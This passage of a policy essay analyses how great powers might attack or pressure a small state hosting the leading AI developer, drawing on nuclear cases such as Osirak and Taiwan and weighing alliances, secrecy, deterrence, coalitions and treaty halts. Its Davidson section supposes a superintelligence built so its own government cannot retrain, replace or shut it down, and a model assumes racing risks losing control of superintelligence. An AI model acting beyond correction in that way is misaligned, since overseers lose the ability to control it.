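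Israel took years to stop Iraq's Osirak reactor, which it feared would produce plutonium for bombs. In 1979 an explosion in France damaged parts for the reactor, and in 1980 someone killed an Egyptian scientist who worked on the Iraqi programme. Both acts are usually attributed to Israel. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in a single raid, before Iraq had fuelled it. Iraq then began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb, which continued until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

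The United States stopped Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme without using force. It feared that a Taiwanese bomb would provoke China, and Taiwan had not fully kept a promise it made to the United States in the 1970s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer who had been spying for the CIA, left for America with his family. The United States then demanded that Taiwan close its main research reactor. Taiwan, which relied on the United States for weapons and for fuel for its nuclear power stations, complied that year.

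The strikes on Iran had a less certain result. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and commanders on 13 June 2025, saying that Iran was close to a bomb, and the United States bombed three sites nine days later. The Pentagon estimated that this had set the programme back by up to two years, but inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, in a much wider war that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and led Iran to strike Gulf states. The second war suggests that the first had not removed the attackers' fears.

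Stronger states have also let rivals go ahead. Israel began building its reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s with French help. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that American support would suffer unless Israel allowed inspections. American visitors toured the site several times but did not find the plutonium separation plant. Egypt considered bombing Dimona in 1967 but did not. By then Israel probably had its first crude weapons, and in 1969 President Nixon stopped pressing Israel as long as it neither tested nor announced a bomb.

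The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, and asked whether the Soviet Union would cooperate. Moscow showed no interest, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. In 1994, the Clinton administration planned a strike on North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but feared a war that would devastate Seoul. It negotiated a freeze instead, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

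Japan's industrial rise in the 1980s is a closer parallel to an economic lead in AI. Many Americans feared that Japan would take over the chip industry, but Washington responded with trade pressure, including a 1986 agreement to open Japan's chip market, followed by tariffs in 1987. Japan was an ally that relied on American troops for its defence, and it grew slowly enough to allow years of bargaining.

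In these cases, force worked best when the stronger side could physically remove what it feared, as Britain did in Copenhagen, and pressure worked best when the weaker side depended on the stronger one, as Taiwan did. Bombing delayed the Iraqi and Iranian programmes but did not end them. For a great power facing a six-month lead in AI, however, a delay might be enough. If a raid set an Israeli developer back by as long as the Pentagon thought the 2025 strikes had set back Iran, every serious rival would have time to catch up.

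These are well-known cases, mostly about nuclear weapons, and they cannot show how often states act. Nuclear programmes also have a clear purpose, while an AI data centre may be used to design both drugs and weapons in the same week.

### Why a great power might hold back

A great power might not believe in a small state's lead until it was too late. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and notes that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Fearon describes a similar mistake before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, when Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, and its chief of staff put the chance of victory at about 50% if Japan attacked at once. Israel could benefit from similar disbelief,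 but only while its factories, purchases and products looked ordinary.

Disbelief could also vanish quickly. The same essay on AI races compares a visible intelligence explosion with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over missiles it had discovered only days earlier. Launching cyberattacks would be a far smaller decision. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of these agencies' ordinary work.

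Alliances make force less likely but do not rule out pressure. Sweden has belonged to NATO since 2024, so a Russian attack on its data centres could bring in the United States. The United States could hardly bomb Sweden or Israel without a political crisis at home. Powell shows that a government may choose war despite heavy losses if victory would help it stay in office. By the same reasoning, a president whose voters sympathised with the target would be less willing to attack. The United States has still put pressure on a friendly government, as when it forced Taiwan to close its reactor.

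Shared gains could protect a small state as much as treaties. If Israel's AI cured diseases and made its American shareholders rich, many people in the United States would lose money if Israel were attacked. Delaney argues that even a state able to overpower China might prefer to keep trading with it, and a great power could reason the same way about a small state that leads in AI. This argument is weaker if the great power could steal the weights and make the drugs itself.

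A great power might also conclude that it could tolerate the small state's lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons, whoever builds them first. Neither measure requires an attack, and a government that trusted its defences would have less reason to strike early. However, such preparations take longer than six months.

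The rivalry between the United States and China could protect a small state or make it a target. China might hesitate to attack an American partner, and the United States might prefer an Israeli lead to a Chinese one. Each would also worry that pressure would make the developer side with the other, as Britain's attack made Denmark side with Napoleon. But Britain attacked because it thought Napoleon would get the Danish fleet if it waited. A great power that expected its main rival to steal or capture the best AI in the world might likewise decide to take it first.

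## How a small state could protect itself

Most published advice on living with the great powers' AI is for *middle powers*, countries such as Britain or Japan that are larger than a small state but much less powerful than the United States or China. It assumes that the country has no frontier developer and fears losing access to other countries' AI. A small state that hosts the leading developer has the opposite problem, because other countries fear what its AI will do to them. Some of the advice therefore applies to it only with the roles reversed, and some doesn't apply at all.

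### Shelter under a great power

The simplest protection is to join one side. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls this alignment and considers the United Arab Emirates a successful case. The UAE gave up the aim of full technological independence and used its money, energy and location to obtain American chips and models on good terms. A state that already had the best models could offer early access to them in return for chips and a promise of defence.

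An aligned state loses some freedom of action, because it may have to adopt its protector's rules and give up trade with the other bloc. The arrangement fails when the protector changes its mind, which can happen quickly. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues report that Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, and that less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government cut off all foreign users. They expect the restrictions to tighten if AI progress speeds up.

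*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls long-term reliance on a stronger ally for protection the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the protector reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. Even then, the smaller ally could do nothing if the protector chose to violate its sovereignty.

A host state would start from a stronger position, but each model it shared would help its protector catch up. Once the United States had equally good AI, it would have less reason to keep its side of the deal. The state should therefore ask first for whatever is hardest to take back, such as chips delivered to its own territory.

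### Davidson's bargain

In a 2026 post for Forethought, Davidson proposed a way to make shelter more dependable for middle powers. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, but he is unsure whether the United States or China will get there first, or which would win the industrial explosion that followed. He argues that the United States therefore needs its allies' chips, equipment and diplomatic support. He thinks the allies should provide these and insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies. They should also receive new technologies, including military ones, and their armed forces should have access comparable to that of American forces.

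Davidson admits enforcing this would be hard. If the United States refused access, Britain could do little alone. The only alternative he finds sensible is siding with China, so the allies would have to be willing to sell China the chips and chipmaking equipment they now sell to America. He concedes this is far outside what politicians currently consider. In the meantime, middle powers could make a cut-off more expensive by building data centres for American developers, buying large stakes in them and becoming major customers.

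The bargain could still collapse once the United States had superintelligence and no longer needed allies. Davidson suggests two remedies. The first, borrowed from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, is to give the allies a way to destroy American data centres if America withdraws access. The second is to design the superintelligence to refuse to help crush other countries. This would bind the United States only if Americans could not retrain the system, replace it or bomb its data centres, which would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI. Inspecting the training run would not be enough to verify such an arrangement, because verifying it would be like predicting the winner of a civil war.

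A host state would be in the opposite bargaining position, because the United States would want access to *its* models. Its threat to switch sides would also be more believable, since it could send model weights to China in hours, whereas redirecting a chip industry takes years. But because it could carry out the threat so quickly, Washington would have a reason to act first, much as Britain did when it took the Danish fleet. A small state might do better to design its AI to refuse to take part in attacks on other countries. This could help with the problem Fearon identified, that a rising state cannot make believable promises, and a state that only wanted to be left alone would give up little. However, its rivals would face the same difficulty in checking that nobody could undo the design.

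### Balancing between two

Other states try to keep both the United States and China interested. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them "technological swing states" and examines how they use strategic ambiguity between the two powers. Chatham House thinks such hedging suits countries like Singapore and Japan, which have the expertise to combine technology from several suppliers and face no immediate threat to their survival. Hedging costs more than relying on one supplier and can make all the suppliers suspicious.

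Balancing becomes harder as governments come to see AI as a weapon. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a great power that expects advanced AI to decide a war will guard its best systems from third countries. The UAE has already had to choose, cutting its AI ties with China to get American chips. Israel would find balancing even harder because it depends on American weapons.

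A host state could offer both great powers the same models on the same day, so that neither had to fear the other getting them first. But both would learn from the models, and the state's lead would shrink with each release. This policy makes sense for a state that wants income and safety more than power.

### Secrecy

Great powers cannot respond to a lead they do not know about, and a small state could hide its lead most easily while it consists of software. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 1% of the world's compute would draw about 240 megawatts, or roughly 3% of the electricity Israel uses, and much of that could pass for ordinary cloud computing. An essay in Persuasion argues that the industrial scale of AI development makes monitoring possible, but warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could end this within a few years.

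A state that hides its lead can't sell its best models, ask an ally for protection or explain to its citizens why it needs their labour. If it hid a six-month lead for four months, its rivals would have little time to organise an embargo, but it would have only two months left to buy machines and build with them. Secrecy would fail soon after mobilisation began, because suppliers would see the large orders for magnets and machine tools. The concealment would by then look like evidence of hostile plans.

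### Deterrence

Davidson recommends that middle powers keep nuclear forces that can survive an attack, mainly for the bargaining power. Among the small states considered here, only Israel could do this, and its weapons would deter only the gravest attacks.

A state without nuclear weapons could threaten to send its model weights to the attacker's main rival. This would cost almost nothing to prepare, and the United States might hesitate to bomb a data centre if China would receive the model an hour later. But the threat would not deter sabotage that nobody can trace. It might also fail against an attacker that would rather let every great power have the model than leave it with the small state. Publishing the weights would be even more dangerous, since criminals and terrorists could use them against any country, including the one that released them.

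### Sharing the gains

A gentler approach is to let other countries benefit from the state's success. Foreign pension funds could own part of the developer, and foreign hospitals could rely on the drugs it designed. The state would give up some profit and some of its lead, because good AI also makes foreign factories more productive.

Theft of the weights would weaken this protection, so the state would do better to sell a service that kept improving than a finished product. It would also have to persuade its customers that the AI was safe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that among twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, only the EU requires developers by law to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the official evaluation bodies can act on what they find. A country that suddenly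 became a host might have no law or inspectors that foreigners would trust.

### Leicht's warning about sovereignty

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks many countries will harm themselves by trying to become self-sufficient in AI. A government that wants a national champion first tells its own agencies to buy domestic models, then makes foreign ones harder for companies to use. Left with worse AI, those companies lose business to foreign competitors, so they ask for protection too. As the outside world speeds up, reopening the market becomes more painful each year. The country may remain comfortable by today's standards but have little that anyone needs, a condition Leicht calls the "permanent periphery".

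He accepts that protection has sometimes worked. Taiwan and South Korea sheltered young industries and later competed abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, unlike ageing rich countries. He would rather middle powers traded data-centre sites and electricity for guaranteed access to American AI, and specialised in things AI companies will still need, such as chipmaking equipment or factories that can make robots and medicines.

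A state that hosts the leading AI developer would not need to protect it from competitors at first. The danger would come if the developer lost its lead and the state protected it rather than admit this. Finland, for example, would have gained nothing by making its companies buy Nokia phones after Apple and Google had overtaken Nokia.

### The price of a joint project

Leicht makes an exception for the case where the best AI is decisive and the United States cannot be trusted to share it. He sees no secure alternative then to building a frontier model, which no middle power could pay for alone. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) proposes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, with open invitations to Britain, Japan and South Korea, and offers of cooperation to countries like Norway and Switzerland. He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, which he calls an educated guess.

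| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips in secure data centres | 275 to 300 |
| Compensation for voters, industries and host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying about half of the members' existing AI sector | 25 |
| Rented compute and government supercomputers | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

That comes to $125 billion a year, about half a per cent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia but a fifth of Israel's. In an interview with Tom Reed in June 2026, Leicht said he expected the price to rise by around $100 billion for every six months of delay.

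Leicht sets other conditions besides money. Exceptional researchers would have to run the project like a private company, while a senior official from each country dealt with the governments. Members would have to commit most of their funds, staff and infrastructure irrevocably, because the United States would try to buy them off one at a time. They would also need a "coercion shield", Leicht's term for a threat to withhold lithography machines and materials if Washington blocked chip sales to the project. He hopes that Nvidia, which depends on those supplies, would then lobby for the project. If all these conditions were met, the project might have a frontier model within two years of its launch. He writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen" and doubts that any government will agree to it.

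The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is more hopeful and much cheaper. It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some chips but not enough of each to stay at the frontier alone. They would pool public machines such as Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 AI chips, and five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each. The partnership would gather its leading researchers in a few centres. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive access in proportion, a system modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. The partnership would try to make up for having fewer chips than the Americans by finding better algorithms and building more trustworthy models.

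The two plans differ in scale. The gigafactories would supply about a sixth of the chips Leicht thinks necessary, and the blueprint puts the cost of infrastructure at tens of billions of dollars. According to the blueprint, a partnership that fell short would still leave its members with useful data centres and skills. Leicht answers that a model a few months behind would be little help if America withheld its best ones, and that buying American models would be cheaper if it did not. His budget looks more realistic, given what Anthropic pays for a single rental of chips. Both plans also assume that the United States will keep selling the chips.

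Pooling has been modest so far, and no such effort comes close to training a frontier model. In November 2026, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in setting up an AI defence centre to share good practice and anticipate advances, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026).

A small host state would immediately give such a coalition what it most lacks, a working frontier developer. Austria had hoped to get one by attracting Anthropic to the EU. The host would gain chips in return. Adding the EU's 5% of world compute to a host's 1% would cut the American advantage in compute from fiftyfold to about eightfold.

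But the other members would want data centres and factories on their own soil and a vote on who could use the models. The host would lose the exclusive control that uniting the state with the developer was meant to secure. It would also have to join early, because governments could easily spend six months negotiating the treaty. If the United States then persuaded a large member to leave, the host would already have shared its secrets and would lose part of its protection.

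### A share of the gain or a chance at all of it

As a rough calculation, suppose Israel can either mobilise alone or join a coalition. If it mobilised alone and succeeded, it would match American output, a fiftyfold rise worth about $30 trillion a year. The coalition produces a quarter of world output and has an 80% chance of doubling it. Doubling would also add about $30 trillion a year, but Israel's share, in proportion to its economy, would be 2%, or $600 billion, enough to double its own output.

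The table gives the chance of success at which going it alone becomes the better choice. In the mild case, a failed attempt leaves Israel as rich as it is now. In the harsh case, it brings an embargo that cuts output to a third.

| How Israel values the result | Mild failure | Harsh failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every extra dollar counts equally | 1.6% | 3% |
| Every doubling of output counts equally | 14% | 33% |

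The second row is closer to how most people value money, since a family's first doubling of income usually matters more to it than another thousand dollars does to a billionaire. If each of the eight steps had a 70% chance of success, the whole attempt would have about a 6% chance. At those odds, a government that counted dollars would go it alone, while one that counted doublings would join the coalition. If each step had a 90% chance, the whole attempt would have a 43% chance, and both governments would go it alone. A war would be worse than either kind of failure in the table, so the risk of one would make joining more attractive.

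The host could also bargain for more than 2% of the shared gain, since the coalition would depend on its developer. With a tenth, its output would rise sixfold if the coalition succeeded. Joining would then be better than a 6% chance of succeeding alone, even for a government that valued every extra dollar equally.

### A negotiated halt

The host could also offer to stop development if everyone else did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when halting would serve a state's own interests. In its model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but it also creates a risk that pausing avoids: a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, which would be a catastrophe for both states.

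A safe win is worth 1 to a state. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so with W = 1 the loser gets nothing. C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale, and L is a state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice. With W = 1 and little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas in the paper's appendix reduce to these conditions for pausing:

if the rival pauses: C ≥ 5.2L − 1

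if the rival races: C ≥ 19.7L − 1

| State's chance of winning on equal terms | Harm needed to pause if the rival pauses | Harm needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Two evenly matched states would therefore keep a mutual pause if they thought a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning was good. But if they thought a catastrophe less than 8.9 times as bad, each would still race if it expected the other to, so the outcome would depend on trust. A smaller prize makes a pause easier, and lowering W to 0.7 reduces the 1.6 threshold to 0.8. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built has a similar effect. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a halt harder to sustain.

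In this model the leader is the readiest to pause, but the model assumes that a pause leaves each side's chances of winning unchanged. A small state that is ahead leads in algorithms but trails badly in chips, so it would probably lose its lead during a long halt. If the halt cut its chance of winning from 90% to 10%, and the model's other assumptions held, it would gain from a mutual pause only if a catastrophe were more than about five times as bad as winning was good. To agree to a pause, it would need to be very worried about losing control of its AI, or to receive something valuable in exchange for its lead.

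A small state hosting a frontier AI developer would have to negotiate protections before signing a treaty on AI. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, which could later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". A small host would have such leverage only while it led the field. It could ask for a seat on the council, a guarantee against attack, and chips for permitted uses such as medical research.

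Staying outside a halt would be difficult. MIRI, which drafted the treaty, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter countries that refused to join. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that smaller countries begin without the great powers, using penalties that rise from export controls to complete economic isolation. The agreement would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's output and 20% of its people. Europe and the other rich democracies outside the United States would easily meet the output threshold but have only about a tenth of the world's people, so they would need a country like India to join.

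Even according to the proposal, economic isolation might not stop a great power that believed superintelligence was close. Isolation would hurt a state as dependent on imports as Israel or Singapore much sooner.
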